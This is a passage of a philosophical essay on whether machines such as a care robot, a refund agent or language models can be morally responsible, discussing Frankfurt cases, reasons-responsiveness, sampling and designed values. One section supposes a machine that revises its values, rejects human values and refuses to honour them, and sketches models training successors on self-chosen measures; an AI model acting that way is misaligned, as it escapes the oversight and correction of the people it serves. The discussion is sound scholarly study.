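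One weakness in this argument is that it treats behaviour as what we judge because behaviour is how we find out about people's reasons. A doctor diagnoses an infection from a fever, but the two are different. When we learn more about someone's reasons, our judgment changes even if the behaviour stays the same. If a patient's family learns that a nurse was kind to him only to get into his will, they will withdraw their gratitude, although the nurse treated him just as well as they had thought. Gogoshin grants that we care about motives but says that our practices can't track them well enough. That is a reason to blame cautiously, but it doesn't show that motives are irrelevant to who is responsible.

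A better reply focuses on the word "reliably". Gogoshin must mean that the robot would also do the right thing in new cases, including ones its designers never imagined, like the stretched chart. A good record alone isn't enough, because it fits honesty, quonesty and countless other rules. Careful engineering might secure this reliability in a narrow job, such as reminding patients of their appointments, without any grasp of morality. But it is hard to see what could secure it across the whole range of situations an ordinary adult faces, except some grasp of what is wrong with deceiving people. If nothing else could, the conformity Gogoshin requires would usually depend, outside narrow roles, on the kind of understanding she hoped to do without.

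She could insist that a large enough set of learned reflexes would do instead, and nobody can rule that out. Semler's example of an agent with a moral rulebook shows what would still be missing. Suppose the rulebook happens to be perfect, so the agent never does wrong. If it had contained a misprint requiring the agent to lie to patients on Tuesdays, the agent would have lied just as readily, unable to recognize the mistake. It would therefore be strange to praise the agent for its honesty, though we might admire the rulebook's author.

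Gogoshin's standard also gives the wrong result about some people. She holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsible agency, even though we treat them as responsible. Consider a doctor who has lied to his patients for twenty years because it saves him time. He can explain why lying to his patients wrongs them, and he is furious when anyone deceives him. On Gogoshin's account, his long record counts against his being responsible at all. More plausibly, he is to blame because he understood the rule the whole time.

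## Having the potential to follow different rules

Suppose a doctor lied to his patients for twenty years, though he understood the rule against lying. Most people would say he could have followed it. If a brain tumour had made it impossible for him to tell the truth, they would blame him less, despite his understanding. Many people think machines lack the potential to follow different rules. A care robot does what its program makes it do, so it seems that it could never have followed any other rule. Whether this matters for moral agency depends on what "could" means.

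### Four things "could" might mean

It might mean any of the following:

- *Breach*: the agent could break its rule.
- *Replacement*: others could install a different rule.
- *Responsiveness*: the agent would adopt a different rule if it saw good reason to.
- *Revision*: the agent can itself question its rules and replace them.

Suppose a clerk's employer requires her to send every complaint to head office. She could break the rule by throwing a complaint away, and her employer could replace the rule. She is responsive if she would start sending complaints elsewhere after learning that head office shreds them. She is capable of revision if she can ask herself, unprompted, whether the rule helps customers. Responsiveness and revision often occur together, but some people change their minds when shown a good reason and rarely examine their rules otherwise, while others often re-examine their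 principles but adopt whatever is fashionable.

The table applies the four senses to a thermostat with a dial, a robot with several sets of rules and a switch, a company that can amend its charter, and Ana, a nurse whose good character is so settled that she could not bring herself to rob a patient.

| | Breach | Replacement | Responsiveness | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it can only malfunction | Yes, anyone can turn the dial | No | No |
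| Switchable robot | Only if its design lets something outweigh the rule | Yes, the operator can flip the switch | No, if only the operator's choice matters | No |
| Company | Yes, its board can act against the charter | Yes, for instance through a change in the law | Only if reasons reach the people who can change its rules | Yes, by its own amendment procedure |
| Ana | She has the skills to rob someone but could not bring herself to do it | Hardly, short of brainwashing | Yes | Yes, though she would not give up her concern for others |

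Adding a sensor that flips the robot's switch whenever it moves from the hospital to the nursing home would not change much, because the robot would have one longer rule with a clause for each building. Ana, by contrast, would change her habit of softening bad news if she learned that it left patients unprepared, and she would do so *because* her character is fixed.

Moral agency clearly does not require replacement. The thermostat has it fully, while Ana has hardly any of it and is no less a moral agent. Her case also casts doubt on breach as a requirement, the sense people usually have in mind when they say a machine has no choice.

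### The argument from programming

The case against machines runs as follows:

1. An agent is responsible for following a rule only if it could have followed a different one.
2. A programmed system could not have followed a different rule.
3. So a programmed system is not responsible for following its rule.

Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, come close to the first premise when they write that a responsible agent is by definition able to choose whether to comply with a rule or breach it. They mean this in a weak sense, because they also think that nobody's will is free of causes and that we sometimes judge people *as if* they could have acted otherwise. They exclude AI systems from moral agency mainly because such systems lack self-awareness. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) offer some support for the second premise. They argue that current AI systems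 operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives and lack the critical self-reflection that full autonomy requires, though they do not claim this of every future system.

The argument works only if "could" has the same sense in both premises. If it means that an agent's rules can be replaced, the second premise is false, since an operator can change the robot's rules in seconds. If it means that an agent can break its rules, the first premise applies the *principle of alternative possibilities*, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have done something else.

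The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) reviews the reasons for accepting this principle. One is that we blame Kurt for stealing John's lunch, but not if a neurological disorder compelled him to steal it. Another is that "ought" implies "can". If Kristin is to blame for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it, so she could have refrained. But this second argument covers only blame, because when someone does what she ought to do, the principle that "ought" implies "can" shows only that she could do it, not that she could have acted badly.

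Cases like Kurt's have the same weakness as arguments from psychopathy. A person acting under a compulsion lacks alternatives, but he may also be unable to govern himself by reasons, and we may excuse him because of that inability. To test the principle, we need a case in which someone lacks only alternatives.

### Jones and Black

Frankfurt (1969) set out to describe such a person in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. Suppose Jones decides to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of terror, we excuse him. But suppose he would have given in to the threat if necessary, yet acts solely on his original decision. The threat then did not contribute to his act, and it does not seem to make him any less responsible.

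One might object that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the story. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not reveal his intentions. He watches Jones closely, and if Jones is about to decide on something else, Black will use hypnosis or manipulate his brain to change the decision. Black can predict what Jones will decide because, for instance, Jones's face always twitches before he chooses one option and never before he chooses the other. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does not intervene. Jones could not have done otherwise, but everything happened as it would have without Black. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible. He proposes a new principle, that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

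Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a machine could take Black's place. Engineers can build something similar into a robot. Suppose the care robot has a separate safety module that freezes its arm whenever it starts to force a pill on someone. If the robot holds back because the resident has refused, the module plays no part, so the robot deserves whatever credit it would have deserved without the module. If it reaches for the resident's jaw and the module stops it, it deserves no credit for stopping. The comparison isn't exact, because the module blocks only the act, and the robot could still have *decided* to force the pill. To match Black, the module would have to correct the robot's decisions too.

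Defenders of the principle reply with a dilemma about the twitch. If the twitch guarantees what Jones will decide, an earlier cause has already determined his decision, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the twitch does not guarantee it, Jones could still have decided differently, so he had an alternative.

Derk Pereboom tries to escape the dilemma with the case of a man considering an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and even then he might not. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make him cheat if such a reason occurred to him. No such reason occurs to him, and he cheats of his own accord. Nothing determined his choice, since a moral reason could have occurred to him at any moment. But he could not have chosen to be honest, because the device would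 have intervened first.

Philosophers still disagree about whether any such case succeeds. Some critics are *compatibilists*, who hold that free will and responsibility are compatible with determinism. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism but maintains that Frankfurt's stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the commonsense view.

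The most useful reply to Frankfurt here distinguishes having a general ability from being able to use it on a particular occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tim, who has the skill to drive but is stranded miles from any car. Similarly, Black leaves Jones's general ability to decide otherwise intact and would only stop him from using it. So even if Frankfurt is right that Jones needs no alternative at the moment of action, Jones may still need the general ability to choose one. A condition that requires the potential to follow different rules can therefore survive Frankfurt's argument if "potential" means this general ability and a different rule need not be available on every occasion.

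### Luther and the drowning child

According to tradition, when Martin Luther was told to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church, he answered, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett points out that we regard this as a free choice even if Luther meant it literally, because he was the author of his act. List replies that Luther *could* have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

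List is right to distinguish being unable from being unwilling, but the distinction needs support. Someone might also say that a kleptomaniac could stop stealing if he gave up his urge to steal. The difference is presumably that Luther endorsed his values and would have considered an argument against them, while the kleptomaniac's urge persists whatever he thinks of it. If so, Luther's freedom depends less on whether he could have recanted than on how his values related to reasons.

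Another way to defend the principle is to look at Luther's past. Perhaps his conscience left him no alternative, but he had formed it by earlier choices in which he did have alternatives. In the same way, we blame a man who can't control his fists when he is drunk if he chose to start drinking. This would exclude a robot whose designers gave it a good character before it had made any choices. Thomas Reid made a similar complaint about Cato, whom people called good because he could not be otherwise. If that were literally true, Reid thought, it would be praise for Cato's constitution, which was no more his own work than his existence was. (The next section asks whether a character that others have installed can be an agent's own.)

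Susan Wolf argues that praise and blame require different kinds of freedom. In *Asymmetrical freedom* (1980), she holds that people who do the right thing for the right reasons can be responsible for it even if they were determined to do it, while people who do wrong are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. Her 1990 book *Freedom within Reason* gives the example of a woman who sees a child drowning and jumps into the sea without stopping to think. She understands the situation so well, and her moral commitment is so strong, that she could not have stayed on the beach, yet she still deserves praise. But if a deprived childhood has left someone unable to do the right thing for the right reasons, we don't think he deserves blame.

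Wolf thinks the ability that matters is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, which includes knowing what is right and acting on that knowledge. The rescuer exercises this ability, and she would gain nothing worth having if she could also ignore every good reason she had.

In *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, a review of Wolf's book, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) agree with her about the rescuer but not about wrongdoers. They imagine that Joe plans to push a child off a pier. Max, who approves of the plan, has secretly installed a device in Joe's brain that will make him do it if he wavers. Joe pushes the child without wavering. He could not have done otherwise, but he is obviously to blame.

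This refutes Wolf's claim as she usually puts it. But Fischer and Ravizza acknowledge that she could limit it to cases where whatever makes the act inevitable also helps to produce it, which Max's device does not. They doubt that this weaker claim would do much to relieve traditional worries about free will, but it gives plausible results for machines. If a robot understands people's needs so well that it always treats them kindly, the inevitability of its kindness is no reason to withhold praise. If its makers left it unable to see anything wrong with cruelty, they are to blame for what it does, rather than the robot.

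### Receptivity and reactivity

Fischer and Ravizza take Frankfurt's story to show that responsibility depends on what actually produced the act. Suppose Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers right, and if she had tried to go anywhere else, her instructor would have taken over and steered right himself. Sally lacks *regulative control* because she could not have made the car go another way, but she has *guidance control* because her own steering takes the car right.

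In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza explain guidance control in terms of the *mechanism* that produces an act, such as ordinary deliberation. The mechanism must be the agent's own and must respond to reasons. To test for responsiveness, we hold the mechanism fixed, leave out interveners like Black and the instructor, and consider what it would do if the reasons were different. Responsiveness has two parts. *Receptivity* is the capacity to recognise reasons, and *reactivity* is the capacity to translate them into choices and actions. Receptivity is the stronger requirement, because the agent must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and some of those reasons must be moral. Reactivity requires only that the mechanism would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation.

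The company that sells dangerous heaters could fail to be receptive to reasons or fail to react to them. A board that would see a reason for a recall in three house fires but not in thirty is not receptive in an intelligible way. A board that withdraws products only when the share price falls reacts to reasons, but it is not receptive to moral ones. A board would be receptive without being reactive if it read every safety report and ranked the risks correctly but still put sales targets first.

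The weak requirement for reactivity causes trouble because the company would meet it even if only a fire at its own headquarters could make it recall its heaters. Fischer and Ravizza argue that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. This is fairly plausible for a person, since someone who can get out of bed to escape a fire can presumably get out of bed for other reasons. It is less plausible for a company, where different departments may handle news of a fire at headquarters and news of a fire in a customer's kitchen. We should therefore want evidence that the company would react to several kinds of moral reason.

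The account so far concerns different *acts*, but an agent could vary its acts while always applying the same rule. Suppose the care robot's rule forbids it to give medicine to anyone who says no. One resident can no longer speak after a stroke, so she refuses by turning her head away from the spoon. The robot has responded to every spoken refusal for years, but it keeps bringing the spoon back to her mouth. If it understood why a spoken refusal matters, it would see that the turned head matters for the same reason, and it would follow a better rule from then on.

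This is the responsive sense of "could", and there is a good case that it is necessary. Without it, an agent is like the one with the moral rulebook, who would have followed a misprint as faithfully as any other rule. The condition does not require every rule to be open to change at once, because we can only judge a rule mistaken by some standard. Ana, for example, can question how she delivers bad news while her concern for her patients stays fixed.

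### Whether a program rules out alternatives

If "could" has the responsive sense, the second premise of the argument from programming needs evidence. Being programmed does not by itself prevent a system from changing its rules for good reasons, since its program can specify how it learns from what it encounters. Some people will still object that responsibility requires more than one course of action to be really possible, and that a deterministic program rules this out. List agrees that free will requires alternatives, but he argues that a system running on deterministic algorithms can have them.

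According to List, free will requires three things: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. He defends the second by looking at how we explain what agents do. When we ask why a self-driving car failed to stop, we want to know why it kept going rather than stopping. If we answer by citing the car's goals, we assume that it had both options and chose between them based on those goals. Economists make the same assumption when they explain shoppers' choices.

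He answers the worry about determinism by distinguishing levels of description. Suppose a resident has refused her pill, and missing the dose is somewhat risky. The robot believes both, wants to respect her refusal and keep her safe, and has not yet decided what to do. Call this agent-level state A. Either of two physical states of its circuits, s₁ or s₂, would realise A. They differ only in the last digit of an internal clock, which the program uses to break ties.

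| Physical state now | State of the agent now | Next physical state | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | A | t₁ | Leaves, and tries again in an hour |
| s₂ | A | t₂ | Calls the nurse |

Given s₁, only t₁ can follow, and given s₂, only t₂ can, so the physical process is deterministic. But given A, the robot may leave or call the nurse, because one physical state that realises A leads to the first act and another leads to the second. The system is therefore indeterministic at the agent's level. In List's view, this is the level that matters for free will, because beliefs, options and choices exist at this level.

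The obvious objection is that this openness exists only because we don't know the robot's exact state. The robot is actually in either s₁ or s₂. If it is in s₁, it was always going to leave, and saying "it could have called the nurse" is like saying that the top card of a shuffled pack could be a king when it is already an ace.

List can reply that the openness does not depend on what anyone knows. An engineer who has inspected every circuit and knows that the robot is in s₁ can still truly say that A is compatible with both acts. The same is true of the pack of cards, since being shuffled is compatible with any card's being on top. But List requires more than a coarse description before he ascribes choices to a system. Viewing the system as an agent that makes choices must also give a clearly better explanation. He therefore denies free will to thermostats and chess computers, because we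 can explain them just as well without mentioning choice.

That is a fair answer to the charge of ignorance, but there is still a problem about control. In the model, a digit on a clock, rather than anything the robot believes or wants, determines whether it leaves or calls the nurse. The robot might still pass List's test for causal control, which requires that an intention make the difference to the act. When it leaves, it does so because it intends to, although the clock determined which intention it would form.

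Suppose the resident is choking on the pill. If the robot's reasons are decisive, it may be that every physical state that realises its state of mind leads it to call for help, so that it has no alternative even at the agent's level. Yet this is when we would most want to give it credit. Luther's case may be similar. If his values are part of his state as an agent, and every physical state that realises it leads him to refuse, the model implies that he could not have recanted. List could leave Luther's values out of the state we hold fixed. But then "Luther could have recanted" means that he might have done so with different values, which is much closer to responsiveness than to having more than one course of action open to him.

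One of List's examples also fits responsiveness better. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant, but the choice is still his. It seems to be his because it depends on what he likes. We don't have to suppose that, given the same tastes and the same menu, some arrangement of his neurons would have led him to order wine.

List extends his argument to companies. He quotes Kendy Hess, who argues that they act from their own "actional springs" rather than as puppets of outside forces. However, some of their alternatives are as empty as the robot's. With the same charter, policies and evidence, the heater company might order a recall if one director misses the vote with a cold, but not if she attends. Both decisions are open at the company's level, but that doesn't show whether the company responds to the danger.

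### Why sampling is not choosing

Language models are a real example of this kind of openness. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a separate procedure selects one. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token, while other methods draw at random, perhaps from the fifty most probable. The computer usually generates its random numbers with a deterministic formula and a starting number called a *seed*, so two runs with different seeds are rather like s₁ and s₂. If openness at the agent's level were enough for free will, an engineer could give the refund agent free will by switching from greedy decoding to random sampling.

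Keshet denies that this kind of variation is choice. Random sampling makes an output harder to predict, but it doesn't make the system the author of the output or commit the system to it. He says the same about *reasoning models*, which generate intermediate steps and sometimes several candidate answers before giving a final one. Selecting the candidate that appears most often is not the same as judging that the best reasons support it. Keshet is right about sampling, and List need not disagree, since he thinks free will requires neither unpredictability nor indeterministic algorithms.

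Keshet also draws the stronger conclusion that language models lack free will. He says that free will in the relevant sense requires only responsiveness to reasons and ownership of one's acts, not indeterminism, but he argues that language models fail this test too because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. This argument is weaker, since a process can be statistical at one level and responsive to reasons at another, as may well be true of neural activity in a juror's brain.

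We can separate the effect of random sampling from the effect of reasons by varying the seed and the reasons independently. Suppose we give the refund agent the same honest claim a hundred times with different seeds, then do the same with a forged receipt. If it pays every honest claim and rejects every forged one, in slightly different words each time, sampling affects the wording but the receipt determines the decision. If it pays sixty claims in each batch, chance largely determines the decision. We could not predict which result we would get just from knowing that the system samples its words. Even if the agent responds to forgery, we would need further tests to show that it responds to *moral* reasons.

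Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He describes models that learn to predict the next token of human text, without any sampling during training. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that succeeded in the model's own attempts at a task. This doesn't turn sampling into choice, but it means a model's behaviour reflects more than patterns in human writing.

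His best evidence concerns commitment. A model may assert that one ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. Sometimes the two don't conflict, since anyone should break a promise to meet for lunch to save a drowning child. But a system that endorses whatever the latest prompt suggests has no rule, so it lacks the potential to change its rule. Being able to answer from several moral standpoints on request does not amount to that potential either.

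### Agents that revise their own values

Most machine-learning systems optimise a measure that their designers chose. They can become extremely good at this, but they don't consider whether the measure is worth optimising. A *free agent*, in one sense of the phrase, would also consider that. It would have a model of the world, an evaluation that makes some states of the world more attractive to it than others, and a mental workspace for reasoning. Its designers would choose its initial evaluation, but its reasoning could change that evaluation, much as a philosopher might conclude that animals matter more than she had thought and stop eating meat.

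We could use a language model to build a crude agent that can change the rules it follows. We would tell the model which mathematical measure its training had minimised, ask which measure would produce a more ethical system, train a successor to minimise that one, and repeat. If we count the models and their human assistants as a single agent, that agent would have revised its values.

A sceptic may object that a procedure for revising rules is just another rule, so the agent is still following its program. That is true, but people also revise their values by ways of reasoning they did not choose. The important question is whether the changes track good reasons. An agent that gave up its values whenever it met a clever argument would revise them constantly while hardly responding to good reasons at all.

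Responsiveness requires a moral agent to have some capacity to revise its rules, but not to have rebuilt its morality from the ground up. Imagine a midwife who has always followed her village's customs and never wondered whether they are right. When a mother shows her that one of them harms babies, she gives it up. To do this, she had to be able to see that the custom might be mistaken. Her neighbours can fairly praise her for giving it up, and they could have blamed her if she had ignored the harm.

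The capacity to reject bad rules for good reasons creates a risk that an artificial agent will reject human values. Even if engineers trained it on those values, a machine that was a full moral agent, with beliefs, intentions and emotions such as compassion, might come to think that one of them was mistaken and refuse to honour it, as the child of slave owners might refuse to own slaves. The risk exists even though human communities already have different values, because the machine's might differ from those of every community.

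It would sometimes be good for a machine to follow different rules from ours. A machine with some moral understanding might have objected to witch-hunts five hundred years ago. But the people conducting them would probably have thought it was broken. We might make the same mistake today, or we might trust a machine that was wrong.

Designers could reduce the risk without preventing the machine from thinking. They could let the care robot question any of its rules but give a nurse a veto over what it does, or limit it to yes-or-no answers. If Frankfurt is right, a veto the nurse never needs to use would not make the robot any less responsible for what it decides to do.

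## Whether rules installed by others can be an agent's own

A care robot that can question its rules has to do so by some standard, such as concern for the residents' comfort, and that standard came from its makers too. An agent could therefore understand morality, respond to reasons and revise its rules, yet still seem unfree because somebody else chose what it cares about.

Alfred Mele raised the same problem about people. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and replace them with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and whenever she reflects on her new life she approves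 of it. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant respect. "Autonomous" here means self-governing, which is more than autonomy in the engineer's sense. Hakli and Mäkelä use his example in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) to argue that robots can't be responsible.

On *structural* accounts, autonomy depends only on how an agent's mind is organised now, so Ann and Beth must be equally autonomous. On *historical* accounts, it also depends on how the agent came to have her values.

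### Frankfurt's wanton

Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" gives the best-known structural account. A first-order desire is a desire for something like a cigarette or a walk. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as a smoker's wish that he didn't want cigarettes. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act, and a *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. He illustrates the difference with a doctor who has a second-order desire but no matching second-order volition. The doctor wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

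A *wanton* has no second-order volitions. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons. He also contrasts two drug addicts who both want the drug and also want to stop taking it. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to stop, so when he takes the drug, a desire he doesn't identify with moves him against his will. The wanton addict doesn't care which desire he acts on. He may be very clever about getting the drug, because a wanton can reason about how to satisfy his desires, but he never considers whether they should move him. The refund agent would be a wanton if it worked out how to cut the shop's losses but had no attitude toward being moved by that aim.

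On Frankfurt's view, someone who identifies with the desires that move her is responsible for what she does, whatever caused her to identify with them. He accepted that a manipulator could create a morally free agent. Beth therefore acts freely, and a robot could too if its makers gave it the right structure of desires.

The difficulty is that the brainwashers could also install Beth's second-order volitions. In a passage Lampert quotes in *Persons, Agents, and Machines*, Frankfurt later conceded that a desire doesn't gain authority just by being higher in the hierarchy. But he could reply that nobody chooses the values they start with. If Beth's new values aren't hers because something outside her control produced them, Ann's may not be hers either.

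Part of our reaction to Beth may be sympathy for someone the dean has wronged. But if he had broken her leg, he would also have wronged her, and we wouldn't doubt that her later choices were her own. The brainwashing seems to matter for another reason, which Mele tries to explain.

### Hakli and Mäkelä's argument

For Mele, a value is authentically someone's own only if it isn't *compelled*. A value is compelled if the person can't shed it and didn't arrange this herself. "Can't shed" here means that her psychology prevents her from deliberately bringing about conditions in which she could get rid of the value or greatly weaken it. If a father took a pill to make his love for his children permanent, he couldn't shed that love afterwards, but it would still be his own. Mele adds that if a devil created an adult with values she could never shed, those values would be compelled from the start,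 even though she had no earlier control over her mind for him to override.

Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots, and they defend the same conclusion in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), where they also reject responsible groups made up of people and robots. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a robot has every capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on its values.
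2. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least in some measure.
3. An agent isn't autonomous in acting from compelled values.
4. Every robot has compelled values at the root of what it does, because its makers had to give it some aim.
5. So even this robot isn't responsible for what it does.

Critics of machine responsibility usually name a capacity that robots lack, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next model. In their first premise, Hakli and Mäkelä grant that a robot could have every such capacity. They object to how the robot got those capacities. They accept that upbringing and genes may determine human character, so their objection is to the kind of determination rather than to determinism itself.

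The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise. A robot with no aims wouldn't do anything or even have a reason to learn. In reinforcement learning, for example, designers supply a reward function, which scores the system's behaviour. Hakli and Mäkelä treat this function as something the robot values and can't shed, and argue that it guides everything the robot learns later.

A robot probably does need an initial aim, but it doesn't follow that the robot can never give that aim up. A reward function is part of the training process, which may end before the robot starts work. The robot's resulting aims may match the function only roughly, and whether it could give them up depends on how that particular robot works.

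The third premise may also exclude people. Hakli and Mäkelä say that compulsion needn't come from another agent, and evolution has given us a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar that we didn't choose and most of us can't get rid of. If acting from such attitudes isn't autonomous, we aren't responsible for much of what we do. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that people have other values, which they can use to resist a craving for sugar. But a robot could also have several aims and use some of them to resist others.

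### An engineered human and a strictly raised child

Another of Mele's examples resembles a robot's history more closely than Beth's does. Diana knows everything about the laws and present state of a deterministic universe. She assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, so that it will grow into a man called Ernie who, thirty years later, will deliberate rationally and then perform a certain act. Ernie has excellent self-control, and nobody ever overrides his values.

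Gudmunsen (2023) reports in *Artificial Moral Agency* that Mele expects anyone who thinks responsibility is compatible with determinism to accept that Ernie is responsible. Fischer agrees, although he thinks that brainwashing an adult does undermine responsibility. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, because a new robot, like Ernie, has no earlier values for its makers to override. Their best reply is to compare the robot with the devil's creature instead. But the important difference is that the creature can't shed her values, whereas nothing in the story implies that Ernie can't shed his.

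Derk Pereboom imagines that neuroscientists program a man called Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and that this leads him to kill someone decades later. Plum can generally regulate his conduct by moral reasons. Pereboom still thinks he isn't responsible, and that it makes no difference whether the programming happened forty years before the killing or a few seconds before. He uses the case to argue that nobody is responsible if determinism is true, so those who want to excuse robots but not people can't rely on it.

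Hakli and Mäkelä themselves discuss a strictly raised child, a soldier's son who takes his values from his tyrannical father and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing he grows uncomfortable, goes through a long crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine a robot changing like this, for example by getting bored with factory work and taking up maths.

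It seems fair to blame the son for the killings he committed before he changed, since he could already have questioned what he was doing. Suppose he has a brother whom the same upbringing left unable to question anything. Gudmunsen thinks indoctrination from birth, as in a cult, would probably prevent someone from being responsible, while an ordinary upbringing interferes with only some of a person's habits and tastes. If we excuse the brother but not the son, we do so because of what the brother is now unable to do, not because of who shaped him, since their father shaped both. A structural account could also explain this, because it is a fact about the brother's present abilities.

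### Machines as manipulated people

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that we should excuse machines for the same reason we excuse manipulated people. He accepts, as Frankfurt does, that someone can be responsible even if another person has secretly limited her options. But if X manipulates Y's mind so that she can't conceive of doing anything except hurting Z, Y isn't responsible. Robert Kane calls this *covert nonconstraining control*, in which victims do what they want but someone else has arranged for them to want it.

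Courtenage thinks that design always involves such control. People make a machine to achieve their own goal and need some assurance that it will, so their design fixes what the machine seeks and how it chooses. He adds that a little randomness in the machine's choices wouldn't remove this control, because the designers also decided that it should follow the random result.

Courtenage argues that a machine remains manipulated even if it can rewrite its own values. Suppose the care robot's makers taught it to put safety first, but it notices that residents hate being treated like children and begins to give their wishes more weight. According to Courtenage, the robot judged its old values by standards that its makers also supplied, and if it revises those standards, it must rely on others that they supplied.

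This reply would count against the soldier's son too. He rejected his father's values because bloodshed disturbed him, and he hadn't chosen that sensitivity. The test is again whether the change tracks good reasons, which here depends on whether the robot would have kept its old priorities if the residents had been grateful for the supervision. If it would have changed them anyway, its makers may simply have programmed the change. If its decision depended on how the residents felt, it was responding to a reason, and it matters less that its makers supplied the concern that made it notice.

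It also matters that the brainwashing was covert. If Beth found out what the dean did, examined her new values with that in mind and decided to keep them, they would look more like her own, provided the brainwashers hadn't also fixed the result of that examination. Designers could similarly tell a robot what they built it to want and why.

Courtenage allows that a design might be weak enough to leave room for responsibility. He imagines a robot whose makers tell it to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how from the happy people it meets. He doesn't say how weak a design would have to be, but if a weak enough design is compatible with responsibility, having a designer isn't enough to excuse a machine.

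### Gudmunsen on designing a moral agent

Gudmunsen examines what he calls the *Design Hypothesis*, that designing an agent always deprives it of the autonomy that responsibility requires. He defines designing something as intentionally creating or modifying it so that it has a function, and that function must explain a good deal of what it does. Breeders arguably designed dogs by this definition, but a scientist who changes one gene to protect a future child from cancer hasn't designed the child.

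Gudmunsen wants a historical condition that Beth and Ernie fail but ordinary people meet. He starts from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's proposal that the *causal source* of an act is whatever the act depends on most reliably across different circumstances. If you travel home, the source is normally your own decision, since you would have stayed away if you had decided to. When Ernie acts, the source is what Diana did. Hannah Tierney and David Glick object that a pothole might be the causal source of a crash, but this wouldn't excuse a driver who wasn't watching the road. Gudmunsen therefore counts only sources that are agents, so an agent isn't autonomous in doing something if *another agent's* action is the causal source of it.

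Parents usually pass this test, because chance and evolution determine a child's genes and the child later makes her own decisions. Designers usually fail it, and Gudmunsen thinks this rules out every artificial system that existed when he wrote. But he concludes that the Design Hypothesis is false, because designers could leave an agent's character to natural or random forces. He doubts that choosing desires at random would produce a coherent agent, so he recommends letting artificial agents evolve, with designers steering too little to become the source of the agents' actions.

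His condition has trouble with a variation that Mele suggests, in which an electrical field changes Beth's values exactly as the brainwashers did. Gudmunsen accepts that this Beth would be autonomous. Yet she loses her old values just as suddenly as the brainwashed Beth and has no more say in the new ones. We can be angry with a dean and not with an electrical field, but that difference seems to affect whom else we can blame, not how far Beth governs herself.

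The condition also seems to imply that bad engineering can strengthen a robot's claim to autonomy. Suppose one team gives a care robot exactly the character it planned, while another team's training goes wrong unpredictably and by chance produces a robot with the same character. The second robot would have the better claim, although the two would think and act alike. *Designing responsible agents* (Gudmunsen, 2025) argues more broadly that designed agents can be responsible on all mainstream theories of responsibility, though they are much harder to build on some theories than on others.

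### Whether a company's members make it free

Founders design companies too, by choosing their purpose, structure and first policies. Courtenage still thinks his argument doesn't excuse the heater company, because a company *supervenes* on its members, which means its attitudes can't change unless something about the members changes. The members have free will that the founders didn't design. If directors come to care about pollution, they can give the company an environmental policy. Courtenage holds that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, and the members' freedom makes the company partly free. A machine's users and developers can change it too, but they aren't parts of it.

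Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion from the same dependence, arguing that a group lacks autonomy because free people control it. On their account, members create a group to serve their own purpose, which becomes the core of the group's values, and they remain in control of what the group does.

Courtenage needs some reason to think that the members' freedom becomes the company's. Beth's brainwashers had free will, and that didn't make her free. The same would be true if they had been small enough to live inside her head, so being part of an agent doesn't seem to matter. But Hakli and Mäkelä overstate the members' control. The heater company's rules can commit it to a recall that most of its directors oppose, and the directors may have inherited those rules from people who died long ago.

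A better defence of the company is that it can change its own charter when someone gives it a good reason to. It gets this capacity for revision from its members. But if this capacity is what makes the company free, a machine that acquired it by other means would be free too. Courtenage's last step therefore shows at most that companies already have a way of revising their aims that many machines lack, not that companies can be responsible while machines can't.

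### Applbaum's free government

As Lampert explains, Arthur Applbaum argues in *Legitimacy* (2019) that a government can legitimately rule free people only if it is itself a free group agent. It needs *external* freedom, which means that nobody else controls its choice of ends or takes away its powers. It also needs *internal* freedom, which means that it can consider reasons and endorse some over others, choose in light of the relevant ones, and act on that choice. A government without internal freedom may be a wanton, moved by whichever impulse is strongest.

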